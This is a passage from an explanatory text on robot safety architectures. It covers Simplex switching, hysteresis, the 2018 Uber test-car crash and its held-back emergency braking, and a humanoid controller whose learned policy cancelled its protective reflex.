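The condition on step size applies here too. At 1 metre per second, a robot that checks its sensor every 0.1 seconds can travel another 0.1 metres before it detects the obstacle, so the trigger distance has to be 1.3 metres.

The formula also assumes that the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers 2.2 metres while the robot reacts and brakes, so the trigger distance has to be 3.4 metres, or 3.6 metres including the distance both cover during the sensor interval. Triggering this early causes more false alarms, which is why Uber had held back emergency braking on the test car that crashed in 2018.

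### Simplex: a trigger based on what the backup can do

The Simplex architecture builds this requirement into the decision to switch controllers. It has a complex controller that nobody has been able to verify, a simple verified one, and a decision module that chooses between them. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity".

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains Simplex with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list first, and a simple test checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list again. A robot often cannot check whether a command is the right one, but it can check whether the command would leave it in a state from which the simple controller can recover. Simplex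 rejects any command that might not, and accepts the rest, even though some may be wrong.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these *recoverable states* as ones from which the backup keeps the system within the set permanently. Because the definition accounts for inertia, a robot 0.8 metres from a wall in the stopping example is in a recoverable state at 0.5 metres per second but not at 1. Designers often shrink the set by the furthest the system can move in one time step, which serves the same purpose as the margin *d*.

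Viewed as a priority list, Simplex has two entries, with the backup on top. The condition that triggers the backup comes from an analysis of what the backup can do, whereas the designer of a plain reflex may guess the distance at which it triggers. The backup does not have to be able to do the system's normal job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the backup in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from crashing into the ground, as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

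Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary controller can handle.

The guarantee depends on the backup and the decision module running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must execute in every control cycle, and that an operating system crash can stop them. Sha therefore also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. A behaviour tree has no such protection unless its designer adds it.

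It is sometimes difficult to prove that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks provably prevent collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands.

### A delivery robot on a pavement

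Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a delivery robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. The robot was meant to stay within 1 metre of its planned path, because the pavement was about 2 metres wide. A learned policy steered it. The backup was pure pursuit, a simple method that steers towards a point a fixed distance ahead on the path, with the robot's speed limited to 0.5 metres per second.

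To find out where the backup could recover, they simulated it from 11,907 starting positions on each of 100 random paths. Within the region they judged recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. Because it could move 5 centimetres in one control period, they set the switching limit 5 centimetres lower, at 0.631 metres.

On a square track with sharp corners, a policy with deliberately shortened training strayed up to 2.753 metres on its own and 0.936 metres with Simplex. The deviation with Simplex met the 1-metre requirement but exceeded the predicted 0.681 metres, because the random paths had not included such sharp turns. The guarantee depended on the quality of the analysis behind the trigger.

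The fully trained policy strayed up to 1.375 metres alone and 0.708 metres with Simplex, which also cut its average speed from 0.73 to 0.49 metres per second. The backup alone also averaged 0.49 metres per second and strayed only 0.539 metres, so the learned policy brought no apparent benefit on this track. On a gently curving track, Simplex was about 9 per cent faster than the backup and followed the path slightly more closely.

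*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives a reason to accept such drawbacks. Controllers that blend commands, as Rosenblatt's vehicle did, are difficult to certify formally. It also notes that a safe switching rule depends on how the designer characterises the region from which the backup can recover.

### Rapid switching

*Chattering* is rapid switching back and forth between two behaviours. Suppose a robot recharges when its battery falls to 20 per cent and leaves the charger at 21 per cent. With the rates from the battery example, it travels about 9 of the 50 units to its workplace before the battery falls back to 20 per cent and it turns round. It can repeat this all day without doing any work, but it still meets the safety condition because the battery never runs flat.

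Chattering, or rapid switching between two behaviours, is a risk wherever each behaviour pushes the robot into the region where the other takes over. For example, charging raises the battery above the threshold, and working lowers it again. Colledanchise and Ögren prove that the robot does not switch at every step if at least one of the two behaviours moves it away from the boundary and the time steps are short enough. Allen, which added forces, came to rest where the forces from the goal and the obstacle balanced. A robot that switches between approaching and retreating would instead move back and forth across that point.

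The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, the use of different thresholds for starting and stopping a behaviour. If the robot charges to 100 per cent before it leaves, the battery takes over two hours to fall back to 20 per cent.

Hysteresis needs some memory, because a robot with its battery at 50 per cent could be either charging or working. In Colledanchise and Ögren's version, the robot's position serves as that memory. At the charger, the protective behaviour returns Success only at 100 per cent, but anywhere else it returns Success above 20 per cent. The robot relies on the state of the world, as Herbert did with its stopped wheels, so if somebody pushed it off the charger at 50 per cent, it would go to work.

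A collision reflex might stop the robot 1.2 metres from an obstacle and let it drive on only when the way is clear for 1.5 metres. The gap between the two distances prevents jerky stopping and starting behind a slow walker. But in front of a wall the way never clears, so the robot needs another behaviour to turn it.

The other common remedy is a *minimum dwell time*, a set period for which the new controller keeps control after a switch. On the delivery robot it was 12.45 seconds, the longest the backup had taken to return to the path in simulation. At half a metre per second, the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sections of the square track were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. One switch at each corner was therefore enough to leave the backup in control for most of the lap. Jäger and colleagues also blame the cautious estimate of the recoverable region for the lost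 speed.

The dwell time must delay only the return to the learned policy, as it does in the delivery robot's rule. Keeping the backup in control slows the robot, but keeping the learned policy in control for even a second would delay the reflex and use up its stopping distance.

### Learned skills inside a tree

The safety result does not depend on how the task behaviour works, so that behaviour can be a learned policy. But learned behaviours can undo each other's work. Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, trained a simulated agent with two behaviours, one for leaving an unsafe area and one for reaching a goal on its far side. The goal behaviour drove the agent into the area, the safety behaviour drove it back out, and the cycle repeated. More training would not have helped, because each behaviour was doing well by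 its own reward.

Their remedy forbids any action that would undo a step the tree has already completed. A separate network learns which actions those are, using a value similar to a Q-value:

*V*(*x*) = min[*l*(*x*), max *V*(*y*)]

Here *l*(*x*) is positive if situation *x* is allowed and negative if it is not, and the maximum is taken over the situations *y* that the robot can reach next. A Q-value adds up future rewards, so a large reward can make up for a collision, as it did when Humphrys's method was given a high reward for dirt. The value above instead keeps the lowest *l*(*x*) on the best available route, so no later gain can offset it.

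In the simulation, an agent that stepped onto the slope beside the unsafe area slid in, whatever it did. If allowed situations score 1 and forbidden ones −1, the slope has a value of −1 even though it is allowed, because every action there leads to the unsafe area. The agent therefore learned to stay off the slope. The method learns from experience the last point at which the agent can still avoid the unsafe area.

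A harder test used a simulated warehouse, where a small robot had to collect and deliver items without getting too close to a moving forklift. Each version ran 1,000 times:

| Training method | Deliveries completed | Runs in which the robot lost its item | Runs with the forklift too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| Constraints added after training | 44% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
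| Penalty for undoing a step | 83% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Constraints during training | 93% | 0% | 19.3% |

Adding the constraints afterwards made the robot worse at its task. For example, a placing behaviour that has learned to finish by dropping the box has no alternative when the constraint forbids this, so it runs out of time. Adding a safety layer to a finished policy is likely to cause similar problems.

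Even the best version broke the forklift rule in almost a fifth of its runs, although that rule came first in the tree and triggered an emergency stop. Most of those runs still ended in a delivery, so not every breach was a crash. The network had learned about the forklift from recorded data, and nobody had shown that it always reacted early enough. The proof for Sequences does not cover this robot because the proof's first assumption fails. Rietz and colleagues name insufficient data as a possible weakness.

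Learned skills can also fail when one hands over to the next. Under Colledanchise and Ögren's condition for a Fallback, each behaviour must end in a situation from which the next one can succeed. For example, a humanoid lying down sits up, then stands, then walks home, and each movement leaves its head high enough for the next to start. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) examines skills that a neural network learned from images and instructions. In preliminary tests on simulated household tasks, the skills worked better from prepared starting points than from the situations earlier skills left.

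Other researchers have a model write the tree and leave the skills unchanged. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) describes training Pixtral-12B to produce a complete behaviour tree from a picture and an instruction. The tree places checks around risky actions such as closing the gripper. A program can inspect the tree before the robot moves and confirm that a check is there, but it cannot determine from the tree's structure whether the check fires early enough, because that depends on the robot's speed, delay and brakes.

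## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: emergency braking that was held back

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software identified the objects around it, predicted where each would go and planned a path, which is closer to sense-plan-act than to subsumption. The crash is included here because the outcome depended partly on a hand-written rule about when an emergency response could interrupt normal driving.

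The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline taken from the car's records. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added sensors and computers. An Uber employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

### The last 5.6 seconds

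The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. Its radar first detected Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. From then on, the software relied mainly on *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
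| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer round; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
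| 0.2 | Bicycle | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only by tracking that person continuously as a pedestrian.

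The software kept changing its guess at the classification, and each time it discarded the positions it had measured. As a result, it lost 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds it had.

### A one-second hold on braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second squared each second (a limit on *jerk*).

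When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says this second let the software check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator a chance to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could have made the car carry out extreme manoeuvres when there was no hazard.

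If the danger remained after that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed when that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The first response was practically unreachable if the obstacle stayed in the way. The hold began only when avoiding the collision already required more than the limits allowed, and driving towards the obstacle for another second raised the requirement further. The software could brake to its limit only if the hazard eased during that second, for example because a vehicle ahead sped up.

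Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared. That was above Uber's limit, but below the average of 9.0 that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road. One second later the car was about 3.5 metres away, too close for any brakes to stop it in time.

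The same figures give a rough estimate of what other responses would have achieved, starting 1.2 seconds before impact:

| Response | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits at the time | 30 to 35 mph |
| Immediate braking with the higher jerk limit Uber adopted later | 20 to 25 mph |
| Full braking force with no time to build up | The car stops about 1.5 metres short |

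Removing the one-second hold would have helped only modestly unless Uber had also raised the jerk limit. With a limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes needed over a second to reach the maximum braking the software allowed. The table leaves out the extra time a slower car would have given Herzberg to get clear.

Early accounts described a simpler rule. Fortune (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, and that Uber had disabled Volvo's braking system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final report put the time at 1.2 seconds and showed that Uber's software could brake in an emergency, but only under the restrictions above.

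### Two braking systems and no priority between them

The Volvo came from the factory with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the computer was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands.

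The second reason is an arbitration problem. Two protective responses could command the same brakes, and Uber resolved the conflict by removing one of them. Applying the harder of the two braking commands would have kept both, but the car would also have braked for either one's false alarms.

Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to move out of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h).

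The simulation's results may be optimistic. It assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling close to 43 miles per hour, the upper limit for Volvo's pedestrian detection. The three low-speed impacts also imply a larger speed reduction than the 28 miles per hour that the NTSB gives as the system's maximum for pedestrians. Physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, support the general finding. Thatcham recreated the crash with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

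### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing factors at Uber:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of the operators
- a lack of adequate measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails

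It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were that Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation did not sufficiently oversee automated vehicle testing.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

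Uber's practices made such a lapse more likely and harder to catch. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. Cameras in its cars recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving.

A critic at Visual Expert correctly objects that the NTSB's contributing factors leave out the driving software, including its deliberate delay, but the agency's separate findings cover some of this. The NTSB concluded that Uber increased the risk of testing on public roads by programming the car not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its abilities. It accepted that a brief delay in braking might be technically reasonable in software still under development, but objected that Uber combined the delay with weak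 backups, mainly a single person whom it seldom checked.

### Why designers restrict an oversensitive reflex

When a reflex with top priority is wrong, it interrupts every other behaviour. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) quotes the journalist Timothy Lee explaining that more cautious software will brake needlessly more often, which makes the ride safer but less comfortable.

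Emergencies are so rare that even accurate software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a test car drives 2,000 hours a year and encounters two emergencies that require hard braking. If the software raises one false alarm every ten hours, it stops the car needlessly 200 times a year, and only about 1 per cent of its hard stops are justified. For half of them to be justified, false alarms would have to fall to one every 1,000 hours.

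If the software checks for hazards ten times a second, it makes 72 million checks in those 2,000 hours. The 200 false alarms are then one error per 360,000 checks. Reducing them to one per 1,000 hours would require an error rate of one in 36 million.

If a one-second hold removes 95 per cent of the false alarms, the car makes 10 needless stops a year instead of 200, and everyone riding in it would notice the improvement. But the car also responds one second late to both real emergencies, and at 44 miles per hour it travels almost 20 metres in that second. An attentive operator can make up for the delay, so the danger stays hidden until nobody is watching the road. Uber kept 40 of these cars in Tempe. At the rates in this example, they would encounter 80 emergencies a year, and if operators looked away a tenth of the time, eight would happen with nobody watching.

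Braking immediately is still the better choice if missing a real emergency is more than 100 times as bad as a needless stop. Hitting a pedestrian seems clearly that much worse. But a needless stop can cause a crash if another driver is following closely. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed sudden braking.

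Brad Templeton argues in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* that false alarms become rare when an obstacle is very close, so a system should brake then even if it ignores more distant alarms. A system could also brake moderately while it checks whether the obstacle is real, much as Gat's robot Alfred slowed down after a single detection. False alarms were less of a problem for Alfred because it was slow and had no traffic behind it, but moderate braking would still have given Uber's car some of the same protection.

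Fear of false alarms also explains only the one-second check, not the rest of Uber's rule. Once the check had confirmed the hazard, a false alarm was much less likely, yet the software still did not brake hard if a collision was unavoidable. In Tempe, this second part of the rule made little difference by itself, because with 0.2 seconds left, braking at Uber's limit would have reduced the speed by at most about 3 miles per hour.

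### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). By then it had changed both the software and the supervision:

- It gradually removed the one-second hold, and the software now braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the impact.
- It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20.
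- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for which system has priority, depending on the circumstances.
- Two employees rode in each car, and a camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

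Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided her. Uber was testing its own software on a crash it had already studied, but the result suggests that better prediction would have made the emergency rule unnecessary that night.

Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the hold. This is weak evidence about driving at the original speed. Stopping from 25 miles per hour takes about a third of the distance needed from 43, so the software can wait until an obstacle is closer and easier to identify.

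### Emergency braking rules in 2025 and 2026

At the time of the NTSB's report, no US standard required automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted one in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, it mainly requires new cars and light trucks to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Automatic braking must work at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and up to 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

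The standard also includes tests meant to limit false activations, according to *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031* (Jacob, 2026). A manufacturer therefore can't pass with brakes that react to everything or brakes that rarely react.

Carmakers objected that the automatic emergency braking standard would "endlessly" frustrate drivers, and their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025. NHTSA postponed the effective date of its amendments to the standard in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025), but kept the September 2029 compliance deadline.

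On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031 for most manufacturers. The extension is still only a proposal, though some news outlets reported it as final. The agency's main concern was missed hazards, because cars from the 2025 model year did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light in its preliminary tests. Herzberg was crossing at night in front of a car travelling at 44 miles per hour. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), safety advocates called the delay unnecessary.

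False activation is part of the same debate. NHTSA has invited comments and data on the proposal, and SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* suggests that the agency might reconsider the requirement if the responses show that unexpected braking poses significant safety risks. Truck drivers, whose vehicles the standard does not cover, have described systems braking for an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a bend. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, open since May 2023, began with 18 complaints of trucks braking with no obstacle in the road, in some cases to a complete stop in their lane.

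## ReflexArc: a learned humanoid controller that resisted its reflex

*ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a humanoid robot whose main controller weakened its protective reflex. Uber's engineers wrote the rule that held back their car's emergency braking, but nobody wrote such a rule for this robot. The paper traces the effect to the controller's training. A policy that has learned to follow a movement closely also corrects the sudden jerk with which a reflex pulls the robot away from an obstacle.

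### Why the reflex cannot simply take over

When a slightly padded robot hits something, the force first peaks a few tens of milliseconds after contact. A humanoid's control policy typically runs 50 times a second, so a touch signal may wait up to 20 milliseconds for the next update. A reflex wired directly to the motors can act sooner.

On a robot arm, such a reflex can take full control until the danger has passed. But a humanoid depends on its policy for balance, so a reflex that suppressed the policy could make the robot fall. The joints can't be divided between the two controllers either, because moving the torso or knees affects balance directly, and even pulling back a hand can require the rest of the body to move. Both controllers therefore have to command the same joints at the same time.

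The policy is a *motion tracker*. At each update it receives a target pose from a reference movement, such as a recording of a person walking, and sends target joint angles to the motors. Training rewards it for staying close to the target pose. Engineers also push the simulated robot at random during training so that the policy learns to recover.

### From contact to withdrawal in 10 milliseconds

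Wang and colleagues fitted touch-sensitive patches to a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. The patches cover the wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and tops of the feet, the parts that hit things most often. Each patch has 128 pressure points, which the robot reads 300 times a second.

A dangerous contact becomes clearly recognisable only two or three readings (about 7 to 10 milliseconds) after it starts, which is too late, so the detector has to act on the first reading. It sets each point's threshold from its normal noise, then looks for a compact group of neighbouring points that respond together, because vibration spreads more widely. Wang and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this sensitive trigger.

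Next, a program calculates a new pose for the whole body in under 4 milliseconds. The pose moves the struck point away from the obstacle, keeps the supporting feet in place and moves light parts of the body instead of heavy ones where possible. The change in joint angles, Δ*q*, goes straight to the motors less than 10 milliseconds after contact.

### How the policy undoes the withdrawal

Suppose the target pose has the elbow at 40 degrees when the hand hits a shelf:

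1. The reflex bends the elbow by 20 degrees, to 60.
2. At its next update, the policy receives an elbow angle 20 degrees away from the target.
3. It commands a correction towards the target, as it would after a push.
4. The motors receive the reflex and the correction together, so the arm moves part of the way back.

If this policy corrects half of any error, it lowers its command from 40 to 30 degrees. With the reflex added, the motors' target is 50 degrees instead of 60. The correction shrinks as the elbow moves back, and the joint settles at about 53 degrees, so only 13 of the 20 degrees of withdrawal remain.

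Ordinary feedback controllers can also resist a reflex. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes *integral action*, in which a controller adds up an error over time and keeps changing its command until the error disappears. Given enough time, such a controller would completely cancel a constant reflex. An engineer can find the integral term in a hand-written controller and freeze it while the reflex acts, but in a trained policy the correction is spread across the weights of a neural network.

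The survey also warns that when layers disagree, "summing commands can produce an action intended by neither", just as averaging a left turn and a right turn around a rock can steer a vehicle into it.

### Hiding the reflex from the policy

ReflexArc still adds the two commands together. Its remedy is to stop the policy's command from changing in response to the reflex. The software subtracts the reflex from the joint angles that the policy receives, then adds it back to the policy's output:

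*observed angles* = *true angles* − Δ*q*

*motor command* = *policy output* + Δ*q*

In the elbow example, the policy receives 60 − 20 = 40 degrees, which matches its target. It commands 40, the motors receive 60, and the arm keeps its full withdrawal.

This was not enough, because a reflex also changes how the body moves afterwards, and Wang and colleagues found that the compensation returned in a less direct form. They added a training penalty equal to the squared difference between the policy's output and the output it would have given if no reflex had occurred. If the policy commands 37 degrees when it would otherwise have commanded 40, the penalty for that joint is 9. A simulator can supply the no-reflex case for comparison, but a real robot experiences only one of the two cases.

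The policy also needs training with reflexes. Wang and colleagues trained it on 4,096 simulated robots at once, but calculating one robot's reflex would have paused the others. Their program instead saves the state of each collision, calculates all the reflexes together and resumes from the saved states in a separate round of training.

The policy does receive a separate input showing which patch triggered the reflex, where, in which direction, and the size of Δ*q*. It needs this because the reflex changes the robot's pose but keeps its feet in place. The policy then has to walk the robot clear over the next few seconds, even if the reference movement leads towards the obstacle. With a reward for distance alone, the robot tended to twist or drag itself sideways, so Wang and colleagues added a reward for moving like people they had recorded stepping away in different directions.

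These rewards partly conflict, because one favours carrying on as if nothing had happened and the other favours leaving.

### What the hardware tests measured

In the main hardware test, the G1 swung its arm down onto a box fitted with a pressure sensor. Wang and colleagues compared the reflex with an identical one delayed by 20 milliseconds, to imitate a signal that has to pass through the policy first:

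| | Immediate reflex | Reflex delayed by 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| First force peak | 14.25 N | 21.64 N |
| Impulse (force added up over the contact) | 0.1225 N s | 0.2632 N s |

The immediate reflex cut the first peak by 34 per cent and the impulse by 53 per cent. This is good evidence that the reflex should bypass the policy, though a signal arriving at a random moment would wait only 10 milliseconds on average for the next update. The test does not show whether the remedy for cancellation works, since both versions used the same reflex and differed only in timing.

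The other hardware trials were demonstrations. The robot followed recorded walking, dancing and martial arts movements among obstacles, and collided with fixed objects, moving objects and people. Wang and colleagues report that the policy consistently sustained the reflex across more than ten such tasks. Using only the patches on its feet, the robot also stepped over a threshold and climbed a step without vision. For these two tasks, the recovery reward favoured moving forwards, because people who catch a foot on a step usually lift it over.

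A simpler arrangement, tried for remote operation, added Δ*q* to the target pose of ScaleBFM, a general motion tracker that was not retrained. The withdrawal thus became part of the movement the tracker was following. This resembles the advice that higher layers gave lower ones on Tooth and Rocky III. The reflexes were reasonable but came markedly later and built up gradually, because the tracker's training favours smooth movement.

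### What happened without each part

The evidence for cancellation comes from an *ablation study*, which removes one part of a system at a time. The compensation score below is positive when the policy opposes the reflex and negative when the policy reinforces it. Withdrawal is the distance averaged over the period from 0.2 to 1 second after contact.

| Version | Withdrawal | Compensation score | Impulse in first 0.1 s | Survival | Hit the same obstacle again |
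|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.06 cm | −9.1% | 3.42 N s | 99.2% | 59.4% |
| Reflex not hidden from the policy | 6.74 cm | 29.7% | 4.22 N s | 99.2% | 58.3% |
| No reflexes during training | 5.65 cm | 25.0% | 4.34 N s | 82.0% | 90.9% |
| No training to move away | 7.03 cm | −8.7% | 3.63 N s | 77.3% | 88.0% |

When the policy could respond to the reflex, the withdrawal shrank by 39 per cent and the impulse rose by 23 per cent. Survival did not change, so counting only falls would have missed the fault. The robot retreated slightly faster without the remedy (0.475 metres per second) than with it (0.426), which fits the conflict between the two rewards.

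The compensation score is more direct evidence of cancellation than a short withdrawal, which can also occur without cancellation. The version without training to move away withdrew only about 7 centimetres, even though its policy reinforced the reflex. The table has no row for subtracting Δ*q* without the training penalty, so no reported number supports the finding that subtraction alone was insufficient.

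Wang and colleagues do not say whether they ran the ablations in simulation or on the robot. Every survival rate in the table is consistent with 128 trials, in which case the worst version failed 29 times, which suggests simulation. If so, nobody has published a measurement of how strongly the policy cancelled the reflex on a real G1, or of how much the remedy reduced this. Even the full system hit the same obstacle again in about 60% of trials, and the parts of the body without patches have no protection.

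### What the wired robots could not do

Allen's overridden modules had no means of changing their response, so someone who understood the wiring could predict what each override would do.

The modules of Humphrys's house robot learned to compete for control through a bidding system he had designed for that purpose. The humanoid's policy was not designed to compete for control and had no goal of defeating the reflex. It was rewarded for staying close to a reference movement, and cancelling the withdrawal brought the robot closer. Someone reading the reward would notice the problem only if they also considered how the reflex affects the tracking error.

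Allen's top layer also corrected for what the lower layers had done, using odometry to return the robot to its route after a detour. These corrections passed through the Avoid module, so they could not cancel the avoidance. On the humanoid, the policy's corrections reach the same motors as the reflex, with no avoidance module in between.

One way to prevent this conflict is to have no separate reflex command. *BARE* (2026) describes a humanoid that dodges projectiles with a learned correction added to a reference movement. A mask limits the correction to the joints that matter for the current threat, while the reference movement preserves the coordination needed for balance. The reflex is then part of the learned policy, but it has to wait for the policy's next update. This delay matters less for an object the robot can detect before it arrives than for an unexpected contact.

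### Switching the learned controller off for good

Another solution is to let only one controller command the motors at a time. Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, did this on a wheeled robot weighing about 6,000 kilograms. A neural network normally controls the wheel speed on each side. A second controller takes over if the gap between the actual and requested speeds reaches a limit, which tightens from 0.04 to 0.02 metres per second after the start.

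The switch is *latched*, so the network stays off for the rest of the session. The robot needs no dwell time because it never switches back. The second controller has a wider error limit, and the robot shuts down if the error exceeds it.

They ran three experiments on the real robot:

| Controller | Route | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | Circle of 6 m radius | None | Stayed within its limit for 200 seconds |
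| Second controller alone | Same circle | Motor command raised by 8% | Stayed within its wider limit, with larger errors than the network |
| Both, with the latch | S-shaped path | Motor command raised by 15% after 82 seconds | The network exceeded its limit, the second controller took over, and the robot continued |

The takeover worked in the third experiment, with a small spike in the motor commands. *Physical AI* warns that a switch can be unsafe if the new controller starts with out-of-date stored values or an abrupt change of target, so such spikes deserve attention on a machine this heavy. No experiment triggered the shutdown, the final protection. Because of the latch, one passing disturbance leaves the robot with its less accurate controller until the session ends.

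The trigger measures only how well the wheels follow the requested speed. A robot driving at exactly the requested speed into a wall would not set it off. A designer who added a separate braking reflex would also recreate the humanoid's problem, because the second controller sets the motor speed *n* like this:

*n* = −½*ke* − *γθe*/(*o*² − *e*²)

Here *e* is the speed error, *o* is the error limit, *k* and *γ* are fixed settings, and *θ* is a value the controller adjusts as it runs. Braking makes the wheels too slow, so *e* becomes negative and the controller raises the motor speed. The second term grows steeply near the limit. With a limit of 0.04 and *θ* unchanged, it is nearly 15 times as strong at an error of 0.038 as at 0.02. The controller would increasingly resist gentle braking, while hard braking would push the error past the limit and shut the robot down. To avoid this, the reflex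 would have to lower the requested speed instead of acting on the wheels.

Stopping is an acceptable last resort for a slow wheeled robot on firm ground. A humanoid that shut down while walking would fall over.

### A policy that only proposes sub-goals

*Physical AI* notes that planning and constrained control can check a high-level proposal, while a policy that commands the motors' torque directly leaves little room for correction afterwards. In OASIS, a navigation system for wheeled robots (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026), the learned policy proposes only a point to head for, at most 1.35 metres away. A second controller plans the next 1.5 seconds of movement towards that point, within limits on speed, acceleration and distance from obstacles. It also applies *barrier conditions*, which restrict how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle as the gap shrinks.

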